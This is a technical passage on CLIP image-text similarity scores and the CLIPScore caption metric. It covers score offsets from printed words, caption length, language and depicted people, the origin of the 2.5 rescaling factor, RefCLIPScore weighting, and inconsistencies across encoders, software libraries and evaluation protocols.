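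Their remedy, BLISS, shows how much such offsets can reduce accuracy. The figures below are AUROC, the percentage chance that a random anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal image.

| Normal classes out of 10 | Plain similarity to class names | After standardising by class | After also accounting for similarity to the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86.2 | 93.2 | 97.3 |
| 9 | 82.2 | 91.2 | 96.0 |

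Standardising a score by class means subtracting the average score between the class name and known images of that class, then dividing by the standard deviation of those scores. The gain of seven to nine points suggests that correct images score quite differently from one class name to another. Two other image-text models, BLIP and SLIP, showed the same pattern with smaller gains.

The last column is harder to interpret because BLISS uses only the ten highest-scoring dictionary labels for each image, not the average over all 1,850. If the normal classes don't include frogs, a photograph of a frog will score high with "tree frog", which is evidence of an anomaly rather than a correction for an offset. On another dataset, TinyImageNet, removing all the dataset's class names from the dictionary lowered AUROC only from 91.1 to 90.4. But closely related labels would have remained, so part of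 the gain could still come from labels that describe the anomalies.

### Words printed inside the image

When one kind of content scores lower than another, the effect depends on whether all its scores are lower or only those for correct matches. Suppose every Korean caption scored 0.03 lower than its English translation, whether or not it matched the image. Searching among Korean captions would work as before, and only thresholds and comparisons between languages would be affected. If only the correct Korean captions scored lower, they would be harder to tell from incorrect ones, and adding a constant to all Korean scores wouldn't help. Distinguishing these cases requires average scores for both matched and mismatched pairs, but published measurements often include only one of these averages, or only a measure of ranking.

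Of these effects, the effect of printed words in the image has been measured most clearly in cosine units. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) analysed LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned web images. Text-recognition software found words in 55 percent of the images. Lin and colleagues then scored the image-caption pairs with ViT-B/32 before and after filling in the printed words from the surrounding pixels. As a control, they filled in similar areas, placed where text appeared in other images.

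| Version of the image | Average score with its caption |
|---|---|
| No text in the original | 0.322 |
| Text in the original | 0.336 |
| All text filled in | 0.297 |
| Control for all text | 0.326 |
| Only words that also appear in the caption filled in | 0.299 |
| Control for those words | 0.334 |

Images with text score 0.014 higher than images without, but this comparison is hard to trust because LAION-2B contains only pairs that scored at least 0.28 with an OpenAI CLIP model, so both groups are missing their low scores. Editing the images gives a better comparison, because the caption and most of the picture stay the same. Removing the printed words that also appear in the caption lowers the score by 0.035 more than damaging a similar area elsewhere in the image. At a temperature of 0.01, that difference is 3.5 nats, or a factor of about 32 in the ratio to chance. Removing the words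 also leaves the average score only 0.019 above the 0.28 cut-off, so many of these pairs probably passed the filter because of their printed words.

The printed words are part of what links the image to its caption, so their effect isn't simply an offset. A book's title appears with that book's cover and hardly anywhere else, which gives the pair a high PMI. But a high score is then weak evidence that the caption describes anything else in the picture. Lin and colleagues also scored images that contained only a single word on a blank background. With that word as the caption, the average score was 0.317 for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and 0.368 for a model of the same size that OpenCLIP, an open-source project, trained on LAION-2B. COCO captions written by people average 0.303 with OpenAI's model. Rarer words scored slightly higher, which fits the frequency ceiling, but they also tend to be longer,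 and the models handled longer words better.

Image-text pairs that score high because of words printed in the image can be poor training data. Lin and colleagues trained small CLIP models on sets of three million pairs. In one set, painting over the printed text lowered each pair's score by at least 0.3. The original pairs had an average score of 0.376, and a ResNet-50 trained on them classified 0.9 percent of ImageNet images correctly. In another set, painting over the text raised the scores. The original pairs in that set averaged only 0.319, but the same network trained on them reached 18.1 percent.

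### Caption length and sentence order

In *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, Mitra and Kumar (2026) used ViT-B/32 to score 400 artificial captions of different lengths against a single image of random noise. None of the captions describes the noise, so any systematic difference in score must come from the captions. Length accounted for 21 percent of the variance in the scores (95 percent confidence interval 13 to 29 percent).

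That is good evidence for a caption offset related to length, but not enough to correct for one. Mitra and Kumar report the share of variance that length explains, but not how much the cosine changes per word or whether longer captions score higher or lower. The offset might also differ for real photographs. They attribute the offset to CLIP taking its text embedding from a single final token, whose value depends on all the tokens before it. When they averaged over all tokens instead, length explained less than 1 percent of the variance. Averaging evidently matters, but their explanation of why is still a conjecture.

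Long captions also make the score less reliable for ranking. *SPECS* (2025) compared CLIPScore with human grades for captions of different lengths and found that the score works reasonably well below 60 tokens. For longer captions, it recommends a model trained to respond to added details. But training on long captions can create other problems. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) tested Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned for long captions, on DOCCI, a collection of images with detailed descriptions. Swapping the first and fourth sentences of each description lowered text-to-image retrieval by 9.7 percent, although the content was the same, and removing the opening summary sentence lowered it by 17.1 percent. Two equally accurate descriptions can therefore perform differently just because one begins with a summary.

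These results measure how well the model picks out the right image, so they don't show whether long captions need a different threshold. In Lavoie and colleagues' image searches, a caption offset would shift every image's score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged.

### Language

The evidence on language has the same limitation. Gomes, Zerva and Martins (2025), in *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning*, translated human-graded English captions into nine languages and scored them with a multilingual ViT-H/14 model trained on LAION data. The rank correlation with the human grades (Kendall's tau-b) was 0.676 for English and 0.643 for Korean, the lowest of the ten languages. On a second test, VALSE, the model scored the correct caption above an altered one 67.6 percent of the time in English and 58.4 percent in Korean. Guessing would give 50 percent.

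The Korean scores carry less information about fine details. Translation errors could explain part of the loss, even though Gomes and colleagues filtered out poor translations. After they fine-tuned the model on multilingual captions and translated human grades, the difference in rank correlation between English and Korean fell from 0.033 to 0.013, but the difference on VALSE stayed at about nine percentage points.

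These results don't show whether Korean captions score higher or lower overall. Gomes and colleagues report that scores for the same captions are highly correlated between languages, but adding 0.03 to every Korean score would not change that correlation, the rank correlation or the VALSE accuracy. Using one threshold for several languages would require comparing the average scores directly.

### Several objects, unusual styles and specialist fields

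Two correct labels for the same photograph can also score very differently. In *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP on COCO images, which often contain several of the dataset's 80 kinds of object. CLIP tended to score the most prominent object high and the others low. Its mean average precision, which measures how well images containing an object rank above images without it, was 36.9 percent. Chen and colleagues had expected 65.8 percent, based on how often CLIP's top label was correct.

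Part of this shortfall may come from the softmax. Chen and colleagues converted each image's scores into probabilities that sum to one over the 80 labels, so a high score for "dog" lowers the probability of "frisbee" even if the cosine for "frisbee" is high. However, they also scored random crops of each image, in which small objects take up more of the picture, and found objects that CLIP had missed in the full image. A caption that names a small background object therefore probably does score lower than one that names the main subject, though they give no figure in cosine units.

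Levi and Gilboa's examples from ImageNet-R, a collection of sketches, origami and similar renditions, suggest that the effect of style depends on content. Simple, clean sketches had high conformity, while sketches covered in writing had low conformity, so "sketch" is too broad a category to have one fixed offset. The examples compare images only with other images, so they don't show how scores with captions change.

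In a specialist field such as medicine, we can't predict from theory alone whether scores will be higher or lower. A precise radiology report is rare on the web, so in theory it can score high with its scan. But a model that saw few such reports in training may place many scans and reports close together, which would give right and wrong reports similar scores. A hospital would have to measure the shift by scoring its own scans with their matching reports and with other patients' reports. If both averages differ from those on COCO by the same amount, a new threshold is enough. If the averages are closer together than on COCO, the model is also worse at telling right reports from wrong ones.

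### The people in the picture

A caption can fit photographs of two people equally well and still score higher for one of them. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) traced such differences to the training data in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They used classifiers to label the perceived gender of people in nearly all of LAION-400M, which contains 400 million image-text pairs from the web. Then, for each of 2,261 words for social roles and occupations, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they took the images that showed only women or only men and calculated the share that showed women.

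They compared these shares with the scores of CLIP models trained on the same collection. For each word, they subtracted its average cosine with images of men from its average cosine with images of women, then divided the difference by the standard deviation. For a ViT-B/32 model, a linear fit based on the training data explained 71 percent of the variation in this measure between words when the test images came from LAION-400M, and 57 and 64 percent when they came from two other image sets. Results were similar across 12 models.

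The direction of this effect depends on the word, so it is neither a general shift for images of women nor a loss of ranking ability. PMI also predicts it. Suppose men and women appear equally often in the training data, but a word accompanies men four times as often as women. In an ideal model, the word's score would be ln 4, or 1.4 nats, higher for a man than for a woman, which is 0.014 in cosine at a temperature of 0.01. That is small compared with the usual difference between right and wrong captions, but enough to decide many close cases. Girrbach and colleagues divide by the standard deviation, so their results don't give the size in cosine.

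Their results for race and ethnicity were inconclusive, because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't white. But in the training data, people whom the classifier labelled as Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related words about three times as often as their share of the data would suggest. For photographs of these people, an ideal model would add 1.1 nats, or 0.011 in cosine, to the scores of crime-related captions, regardless of what a particular photograph shows.

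Score differences between groups can also change which images remain in a dataset. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examined the use of OpenAI's CLIP to filter CommonPool, a large collection of web image-text pairs that the DataComp project built for research on data selection. The filter was more likely to discard material relating to LGBTQ+ identity and to non-Western regions, and some groups that were already rare lost a larger share of their images than common groups did. We can't tell from discard rates alone how much of this comes from lower scores for equally good captions and how much from captions that fit less well. Human grades for a sample of discarded and retained pairs from each group would separate these two causes.

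## CLIPScore and the meaning of a rescaled score

Papers on image captioning often report CLIPScore, which multiplies the raw cosine similarity by 2.5. A caption offset of 0.02 in cosine becomes 0.05 in CLIPScore, and the score of a typical correct caption goes from 0.30 to 0.75. The larger numbers are easier to read, but they can be mistaken for grades between zero and one.

### Where the factor 2.5 comes from

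To score a caption, Hessel and colleagues put the words "A photo depicts" in front of it, embed the image and the caption with ViT-B/32, and compute

$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5\,\max(s, 0)$$

where $s$ is the raw score. The score of a captioning system is the average over all its captions. The added words slightly improved agreement with human judgements.

Hessel and colleagues multiplied the cosine by 2.5 because the cosines they observed ran from roughly 0 to 0.4, and the factor stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1. They wanted values on about the same scale as other caption metrics, and they warned that other encoders could have a different range. They did not use human grades or any estimate of the probability of a match to choose the factor.

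Some papers leave out the factor of 2.5. *Unifying Vision-Language Latents for Zero-label Image Caption Enhancement* (2025), for example, defines CLIPScore as the plain cosine. A CLIPScore of 0.30 is typical of a correct caption under that definition, but under the original one it means a cosine of 0.12, which is below the average for a caption from another photograph chosen at random.

### What multiplication changes

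The table below uses 0.18 and 0.30 as the typical raw scores of mismatched and matched COCO pairs. The last column gives each score's position between those two values, with the mismatched pair at 0 and the matched pair at 1.

| Pair | Raw score | CLIPScore | Position between the typical pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors at a right angle | 0 | 0 | −1.50 |
| Typical mismatched pair | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0 |
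| Typical matched pair | 0.30 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Slightly higher-scoring pair | 0.31 | 0.775 | 1.08 |
| Top of the observed range | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.83 |
| Identical vectors | 1 | 2.50 | 6.83 |

A caption paired with an unrelated photograph scores 0.45, which looks like a partial match. A score of zero does not mean "unrelated", and the maximum is above one. Rescaling keeps the pairs in the same order, except that any pairs with negative cosines would tie at zero.

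Multiplication also leaves ratios unchanged, so it cannot fix misleading percentages. A rise in cosine similarity from 0.30 to 0.31 is an increase of 3.3 percent, and so is the corresponding rise in CLIPScore from 0.75 to 0.775. But either rise covers 8.3 percent of the distance between the typical mismatched and matched pairs. If a system's captions average 0.30, moving one in twelve of them to the wrong photographs lowers the average by about 0.01, a difference that can look negligible in a results table.

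### BERTScore's baseline

Hessel and colleagues cite BERTScore as the precedent for their rescaling, but BERTScore uses a different operation. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) compares a machine-written sentence with a human reference. A language model gives each token a vector that depends on the rest of its sentence. The metric matches each token with the most similar token in the other sentence and averages the cosines of the matched pairs. It does this in both directions and combines the two averages into one score.

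These scores also fall in a narrow range. For each language and each language model, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues therefore paired a million random sentences from the web with other random sentences and took the average score as a baseline $b$. The rescaled score is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{R-b}{1-b}$$

After rescaling, zero is the average score for unrelated sentences, and one is the score of a sentence compared with itself. The documentation of the *bert score* package gives an example in which rescaling changes a score of 0.959 to 0.759. This implies a baseline of about 0.83, which is the average score for two unrelated sentences before rescaling.

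The same formula would not work well for CLIP. With a baseline of 0.18, a matched pair with a cosine of 0.30 would score (0.30 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18), or about 0.15. BERTScore can use 1 as its upper end because identical sentences reach it, but correct captions rarely exceed a cosine of 0.40. A readable scale for captions needs a measured value at both ends, as in the last column of the table above. Even then, the two ends would be averages for one collection, and rescaling would not remove the offsets of individual images and captions.

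A fixed baseline does not improve the ranking either. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues introduced it only to make scores more readable, and it leaves BERTScore's agreement with human judgements unchanged.

### RefCLIPScore, where the factor changes rankings

When human captions for the image are available, Hessel and colleagues also compare the candidate caption with those references. CLIP's text encoder embeds them all, and the highest cosine between the candidate and any reference becomes $r$. If $r$ is not negative, RefCLIPScore is the harmonic mean of CLIPScore and $r$. Writing $w$ for the factor 2.5 and assuming a positive raw score,

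$$\text{RefCLIPScore} = \frac{2\,w s\,r}{w s + r}$$

A harmonic mean depends more on the smaller of its two inputs. Without the factor, the image cosine is nearly always the smaller, because CLIP's text-text cosines are much higher than its image-text cosines. The factor brings the two closer, so it affects which caption scores higher. Here is an example with two captions for the same photograph.

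| | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| Image cosine | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Highest reference cosine | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Harmonic mean with the factor 2.5 | 0.747 | 0.768 |
| Harmonic mean without the factor | 0.439 | 0.421 |

Caption B wins with the factor and caption A wins without it. The order changes at a factor of about 1.77.

We can also work out how strongly each input counts. Differentiating the formula shows that a small change in the image cosine has

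$$\frac{r^2}{w\,s^2}$$

times the effect of an equal change in the reference cosine. For an image cosine of 0.30 and a reference cosine of 0.775, midway between the two captions, that ratio is 6.7 without the factor and 2.7 with it. So what looks like a cosmetic choice in CLIPScore sets the relative weight of two kinds of evidence in RefCLIPScore.

Hessel and colleagues kept the factor in RefCLIPScore for this reason. They plotted both kinds of cosine for four collections and found that multiplying the image cosines by 2.5 made the two distributions more alike, which gives the image and the references roughly equal weight. The illustrative averages used earlier for ViT-B/32 are also similar once the image cosine is multiplied. An unrelated caption then gets 0.45 from the image and would have a cosine of 0.52 with a typical other text. The same factor could give quite different weights with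 a different encoder.

RefCLIPScore also depends on the number of references. Since it uses the highest reference cosine, adding a reference can raise the score but never lower it. The same caption and image might score 0.75 with one reference and higher with five.

### How Hessel and colleagues tested the metric

Their main measure was Kendall's tau, which compares the metric's ordering with the human ordering for every pair of judgements with different human grades. It is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by a normalising constant. The table shows tau multiplied by 100, as is usual in captioning papers.

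| Collection | Human judgements | CLIPScore | Best alternative without CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8K-Expert | 5,664 image-caption pairs, three grades each, from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (no errors) | 51.2 | 50.1 (ViLBERTScore-F) |
| Composite | 12,000 grades for captions of COCO, Flickr8k and Flickr30k photographs | 53.8 | 52.4 (ViLBERTScore-F) |
| Flickr8K-CF | 48,000 pairs, at least three yes-or-no judgements each | 34.4 | 29.5 (LEIC) |
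| Twitter alt-text | 2,800 grades for likely usefulness, from 0 to 3 | 48.4 | 25 (length of the text alone) |

RefCLIPScore did even better on the first three collections, scoring 53.0, 55.4 and 36.4. These were strong results in 2021 because the competing metrics in the table either used human references or had been trained for the task.

The Twitter result is for alt-text, the description that users attach to an image for people who cannot see it. It covers a wider range of images, including screenshots and memes. CLIPScore's large lead over other metrics here is weak evidence that it is better, though, because this collection has no reference descriptions. Hessel and colleagues substituted the text of the tweet, which often doesn't describe the image.

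Because CLIP might have seen the test images during training, Hessel and colleagues also tested CLIPScore on 250 of their own photographs that had never been online. Two captioning systems described each photograph, and three of the researchers chose the more accurate caption. CLIPScore agreed with the majority 86 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent agreement among the researchers and 72 percent for always picking the shorter caption. Memorised images therefore can't explain most of CLIPScore's success, at least on ordinary photographs.

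CLIPScore did much worse on news photographs, in a test with 2,100 judgements on 106 images from the *New York Times*. Annotators saw the photograph and the newspaper's own caption and chose which of two machine-written captions was closer to the newspaper's. CLIPScore matched their choice 65 percent of the time, while METEOR, which matches words between a caption and its references, did so 93 percent of the time. In one case, the newspaper's caption described a Manhattan home on a tour by the Junior League of New York. Annotators chose the machine caption that mentioned the Junior League. Nothing in the picture showed that this caption was the closer one, and CLIPScore scored the other, about a dining room at Elle Decor, higher.

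The design of the news test also favoured METEOR, since the annotators judged closeness to a reference, which is what METEOR measures. The earlier result of 56.5 percent agreement on pairs of correct human captions has a similar problem. Those raters saw only a reference sentence and the two candidates, not the photograph, so some disagreements could concern details that the reference happened to mention.

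Hessel and colleagues also tested captions that people had written in the style of a given personality, such as dramatic or sympathetic. People found these captions more engaging than plain descriptions 65 percent of the time, but CLIPScore gave the plain description the higher score 80 percent of the time. Between two personality captions, it predicted the more engaging one in 57 percent of cases, no better than caption length did. These results are reasonable for a measure of image-text fit, but they show that CLIPScore does not measure caption quality in general.

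### What a rank correlation can support

Tau depends only on the order of the scores, so a tau of 51.2 cannot show that a CLIPScore of 0.75 means a good caption. Rescaling all the scores to between 0.74 and 0.75 would not change tau, and neither would lowering every score in one collection by 0.20. To read a score as a grade, a user would need to know the average human grade of captions with similar scores and check that this average holds for their own images.

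The size of tau is also hard to interpret. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, split it exactly into two parts:

$$\tau = w_{\text{det}}\,(2\,\text{AUC} - 1) + w_{\text{rank}}\,\tau_A$$

Here AUC is the chance that a caption graded above the lowest level outscores one at the lowest level, so the first term measures how well the metric detects the worst captions. The second term contains $\tau_A$, the rank correlation among the other captions. The weights depend only on how many captions have each grade.

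On Flickr8K-Expert, 58 percent of the grades are the lowest possible, and the weights are 0.65 and 0.16, so even a perfect metric could score no more than 81. Zhang, Li and colleagues measured 51.4 for CLIPScore, almost the same as the original figure. They report values of $\tau_A$ between 0.42 and 0.53 for metrics that go beyond counting shared words. Ranking the better captions can therefore contribute only 7 or 8 points to CLIPScore's total, and the other 43 to 45 come from detecting captions with the lowest grade.

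That is the easier task, and it corresponds to the gap between raw scores of 0.18 and 0.30. On three newer collections of human judgements, Polaris, Nebula and Spica, CLIPScore beats BLEU-1, a simple metric that counts words shared with the references, when all captions are included. When the captions with the lowest grade are excluded, BLEU-1 does better. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that references help to detect small differences in wording and completeness, which an image-text cosine barely captures. RefCLIPScore, which adds references to CLIPScore, recovers most or all of the difference, and this supports their explanation.

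### CLIPScore against newer metrics

CLIPScore is no longer among the best metrics. It ranked 26th of 33 on Flickr8K-Expert in a comparison by Zhang, Li and colleagues, and none of the seven metrics below it uses the image. *Rigel* (2026), a vision-language model fine-tuned on human grades, ranked first with a score of 59.9.

Vision-language models without such fine-tuning also do well. Zhang, Li and colleagues showed three of them an image and a caption, with or without references, asked for a rating from 0 to 9, and averaged the ten digits, weighted by the model's probability for each. With references, the best of these judges reached 60.5 on Polaris and 55.9 on Nebula. *EXPERT* (2025) lists CLIPScore at 52.3 and 46.9 on the same test sets. Without references, the judges' lead is smaller but still substantial. However, the judge that came first on Polaris ranked 17th on Flickr8K-Expert,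 so the order of metrics depends on the dataset.

Results for metrics trained on human grades need some care because the training data can overlap with the test data. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that the training files of EXPERT, another fine-tuned model, contain half of the Polaris test judgements and a quarter of Nebula's. They did not retrain EXPERT, so nobody knows whether the overlap raised its results. When they removed the duplicates from the training data of a different metric, Pearl, its Polaris result fell from 61.3 to 57.6. CLIPScore can't gain from this kind of overlap because it isn't trained on human grades.

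Much of CLIPScore's deficit comes from its old encoder. Gomes and colleagues applied the same formula with 19 encoders. On Flickr8K-Expert, tau rose from 51.5 with ViT-B/32 to 56.6 with a much larger English model from Apple, which closes more than half the distance to Rigel's 59.9. The factor of 2.5 does not affect these correlations. A cosine between two separate embeddings can therefore rank short captions quite well, though a score from the larger model is no longer a CLIPScore in the original sense.

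*BEiTScore* (2026) uses a model of similar size but processes the image and caption together instead of embedding them separately. It reports higher correlations than earlier encoder-based metrics on six benchmarks, by more than nine points in some cases. Zhang, Li and colleagues point out that its model was trained on both the Polaris and Nebula collections, so two of those benchmarks may share test judgements with its training data.

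Most of these comparisons involve short captions. When BEiTScore's developers left out a whole stage of training, its results on the human-judgement benchmarks hardly changed, which they take as a sign that the benchmarks mainly test whether a short caption fits the image overall. Metrics for long captions can also lose accuracy on short ones. On COCO captions graded for correctness, *SPECS* reports a tau of 0.50 for plain CLIP and 0.30 for its own long-caption metric. On Flickr8k, the figures are 0.41 and 0.11.

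## Comparing scores across encoders, software and studies

Two papers that report a CLIPScore may have used different encoders, different multipliers, or different ways of preparing the image and the caption. A reader who knows the multipliers can divide each score by its multiplier, but no such correction exists for a change of encoder.

### Why encoder versions have different scales

Encoder versions can differ in their training data, their modality gap, the constant that training does not determine, and their temperature. A gain of 0.02 in cosine corresponds to two nats at a temperature of 0.01 but one nat at 0.02.

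Hessel and colleagues warned that "the exact parameters of our rescaling method only apply to CLIP ViT-B/32", and said that scores from ViT-L/14, which OpenAI had not yet released, might be distributed differently.

The cleanest way to compare two encoders is to score the same images and texts with both. On Lin and colleagues' pictures of single printed words, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 averaged 0.317 and the OpenCLIP model of the same size averaged 0.368. Multiplying by 2.5 would turn these scores into 0.79 and 0.92.

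Scores for mismatched pairs can differ even more between encoders. The earlier estimates, based on the modality gaps Cai and colleagues reported, give an average COCO score of about 0.01 for ViT-H-14 and 0.34 for ResNet-101. If these estimates are right, an unrelated caption scores higher with ResNet-101 than a correct caption does with ViT-B/32.

No published table appears to give average scores for the same matched and mismatched pairs across the most widely used encoders, such as OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, an OpenCLIP model, SigLIP 2 and a recent multimodal embedding model. Producing one would take little computing time. Hessel and colleagues scored about 4,000 pairs per minute with ViT-B/32 on one consumer graphics card. At that rate, 5,000 matched and 5,000 shuffled COCO pairs would take about two and a half minutes.

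Such a table would help readers recognise a typical score for each encoder, but not convert individual scores from one encoder to another. The larger encoder that Gomes and colleagues substituted for ViT-B/32 had a higher rank correlation with human grades, so the two encoders must rank some captions differently, and no order-preserving conversion can turn one encoder's scores into the other's.

### One name for several quantities

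Published CLIPScores for similar work often lie near either 0.75 or 0.3. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Faster Diffusion* that some papers multiply the cosine similarity by 2.5 and others do not. They use the official CLIPScore code, which includes the factor, to check that images still match their prompts when generation is sped up. They report a score of 0.773 for images from Stable Diffusion, which would be 0.309 without the factor.

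TorchMetrics, a software library for evaluating models, uses a third scale. Lightning AI's *CLIP Score*, a page of the library's documentation, defines the score as 100 times the cosine, with negative values set to zero. The default encoder is ViT-L/14, as in an older version of the page, TorchMetrics' *CLIP Score*. Users can select six other named models, including ViT-B/32, and the score keeps the same name and multiplier. Dividing a TorchMetrics value by 40 puts it on the scale of the original CLIPScore, but a value from the default settings still comes from a different encoder than the original's. PyPI's *CLIP Score for PyTorch* describes a separate package whose default, since an update in April 2025, is ViT-B/32. The two packages can therefore give different scores for the same image-text pair at their default settings.

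The description of the score on Lightning AI's page, as between 0 and 100 and "the closer to 100 the better", seems misleading. In one of the page's own examples, which uses ViT-B/16, an image of random noise scores 24.4 with the text "a photo of a cat". With the same encoder, Goodge and colleagues' CIFAR-10 photographs scored about 25 on this scale with their correct class names. The comparison is loose because it uses a single noise image and slightly different wording.

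TorchMetrics also uses the name CLIPScore for comparing two images or two texts. In its documentation's examples, two images of random noise score 99.5, and a news headline and a sentence about the same event score 91.4.

eval-learn's *CLIP Score*, the documentation of a smaller package, describes its output as a logit, with typical values between 20 and 35 for Stable Diffusion models. For a CLIP model with a temperature of 0.01, the logit and 100 times the cosine are the same number. For a SigLIP model they are not. With the learned scale and bias given earlier, a cosine of 0.10 becomes 10 on one scale and about −1.1 on the other. The eval-learn page also contradicts itself about the default encoder, giving ViT-L/14 in the table of settings and ViT-B/32 in the list of supported models. Anyone using the package should set the encoder explicitly.

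A paper's reported scores sometimes don't match its formula. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (Sadrian Zadeh, Basir and Moshiri, 2026) gives the CLIPScore formula with the factor 2.5, but reports scores between 0.20 and 0.31 for descriptions of traffic scenes. If those scores included the factor, the cosines would lie between 0.08 and 0.13, well below the 0.18 of a typical mismatched pair, so the reported scores are almost certainly unscaled cosines.

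Their RefCLIPScores support this reading. One system described a scene as "it is clear daytime", which matches one of the human references word for word, so its highest reference cosine should be 1. The printed CLIPScore is 0.215, and the printed RefCLIPScore is 0.354, the harmonic mean of 0.215 and 1. With the factor of 2.5, the scores would be 0.54 and 0.70. Multiplying the printed CLIPScore by 2.5 corrects it, but multiplying the printed RefCLIPScore by 2.5 gives 0.89, so correcting a RefCLIPScore also requires the reference cosine.

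*Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) uses "CLIP score" to mean a difference between two average similarities. The method looks for features that lead an image classifier to make mistakes. It generates captions for the misclassified images of one class and extracts the frequent words. Each word's score is its average cosine with the misclassified images minus its average cosine with the correctly classified ones. For photographs of waterbirds, "bamboo" had a score of 2.85, while "bird" was near zero because it fits both groups. Two cosines can differ by at most 2, so Kim and colleagues probably multiplied by 100, which would make the difference for "bamboo" 0.0285.

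Unlike CLIPScore, this kind of score has a meaningful zero, and the subtraction cancels the word's own offset. It does not cancel differences between the two groups of images, so if the misclassified images score higher with texts in general, every word gets a positive CLIP score.

### Prefixes, image preparation and long captions

Two studies that use the same encoder and multiplier can still give the encoder different inputs. One may add the prefix "A photo depicts", which Hessel and colleagues recommend, while the other may use no prefix or "A photo of", which also worked well in their tests. The definition in TorchMetrics includes no prefix, so users who want one have to add it themselves. A shared prefix makes all captions more alike and can change their average score with images. Hessel and colleagues report the prefix's effect on correlation but not on the average score, so their paper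 gives no constant that would correct for a missing prefix.

Image preparation also affects the score. For ViT-B/32, OpenAI's standard procedure shrinks the image until its shorter side has 224 pixels, then keeps the central square. This discards 44 percent of a 16:9 photograph, so correctly mentioning something near the discarded edges can't raise a caption's score. Other software squeezes the whole picture into a square, which keeps the edges but distorts the shapes.

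Pixel values can cause a less visible error. The examples in Lightning AI's documentation use whole numbers from 0 to 254. If the user has already divided the values by 255 and the program divides them again, the encoder receives an almost black image, possibly without any error message.

Scores are also harder to compare when captions exceed the encoder's length limit. Sadrian Zadeh and colleagues compared eight captioning systems on five traffic scenes and marked scores as unavailable when a text was too long. This affected 2 of the 40 CLIPScores and 17 of the 40 RefCLIPScores. More RefCLIPScores were missing because some of the human references were also too long. Averaging the remaining scores would compare systems on different images and leave out the descriptions that were too long.

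Cutting captions at the token limit keeps every image in the comparison, but a mistake in the removed text can't lower the score. Sadrian Zadeh and colleagues mention splitting the text and averaging the parts' scores, but warn that this may not be accurate. On its page, Lightning AI suggests a Long-CLIP model, which raises the limit from 77 to 248 tokens. Researchers who switch to it have to rescore the short captions too, because it is a different encoder version.

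### How the protocol changes agreement with human ratings

Correlations with human ratings depend heavily on how researchers process the ratings, so they can be hard to compare across studies even though multiplying all scores by 2.5 doesn't affect them. In an appendix, Hessel and colleagues describe their attempts to reproduce earlier results and the choices that changed the numbers. The first two rows below give Kendall's tau times 100, and the last gives the percentage of caption pairs for which the metric agreed with most raters. SPICE is a metric that compares the objects, attributes and relations in a caption with those in human references.

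| Collection | Change in protocol | Effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| Flickr8K-Expert | Average the three ratings of each pair first | SPICE: 44.9 to 52.9 |
| Composite | Leave the rated caption among the references | BLEU-1: 31 to 49; SPICE: 40 to 53; RefCLIPScore: 55.4 to 60.0 |
| Pascal-50S | Use 11 human judgements per caption pair instead of 48 | METEOR: 80.1 to 78.2; CLIPScore: 80.7 to 83.7; RefCLIPScore: 83.1 to 83.6 |

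Averaging the three human ratings for each caption raises SPICE's result by eight points, although SPICE's own scores stay the same. The three raters often disagree, and a metric that gives each caption one score can't match all of them. Averaging removes some of that disagreement. Most earlier papers instead treated the 16,992 individual ratings as separate items, as Hessel and colleagues did to obtain CLIPScore's 51.2. Someone who compared that figure with a SPICE result of 52.9 from another paper would wrongly conclude that SPICE is the better metric.

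Papers also mix two versions of Kendall's tau, which treat ties differently. Let $C$ be the number of comparisons that the metric gets right and $D$ the number it gets wrong. For $n$ items with $m$ possible grades, and a metric whose own scores are almost never tied,

$$\tau_c \approx \frac{C-D}{\tfrac{1}{2}n^2\,\frac{m-1}{m}}, \qquad \tau_b \approx \frac{C-D}{\tfrac{1}{2}n^2\,\sqrt{u}}$$

where $u$ is the share of comparisons in which the two human grades differ. With four grades, the factor in $\tau_c$ is 0.75. On Flickr8K-Expert, the maximum of 81 that follows from Zhang, Li and colleagues' analysis implies that $u$ is about 0.61, and its square root is 0.78. CLIPScore's 51.2 is a $\tau_c$, and the same ranking would have a $\tau_b$ of about 49. On Composite, Hessel and colleagues found that the choice moved CIDEr, another metric based on references, from 35 to 38.

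The Composite result has larger consequences. Some of the captions that people graded came from the references. If a graded caption stays there, a metric that counts shared words scores it very high because it matches itself exactly. CLIPScore uses no references, so its result is 53.8 either way. It leads SPICE by more than 13 points when researchers remove the graded caption and by less than one point when they leave it in. Hessel and colleagues argue convincingly for removing it, but they could not tell which choice each earlier paper had made.

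The Pascal-50S figures changed because Hessel and colleagues had mistakenly used a file with 11 human judgements per caption pair, while other papers used one with 48. They corrected their results after Jin-Hwa Kim reported a discrepancy in March 2022. With the smaller file, CLIPScore is 5.5 points ahead of METEOR and almost equal to RefCLIPScore. With the larger one, it is 0.6 points ahead of METEOR and 2.4 points behind RefCLIPScore. A later paper that copies CLIPScore's original figure of 83.7 next to results based on 48 judgements overstates its lead.

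Correlations across whole captioning systems are even weaker evidence because they compare very few systems. A standard test uses the 12 available systems from a 2015 COCO captioning challenge, two of which submitted identical captions. On this test, CLIPScore's rank correlations with two human measures were 0.59 and 0.63.

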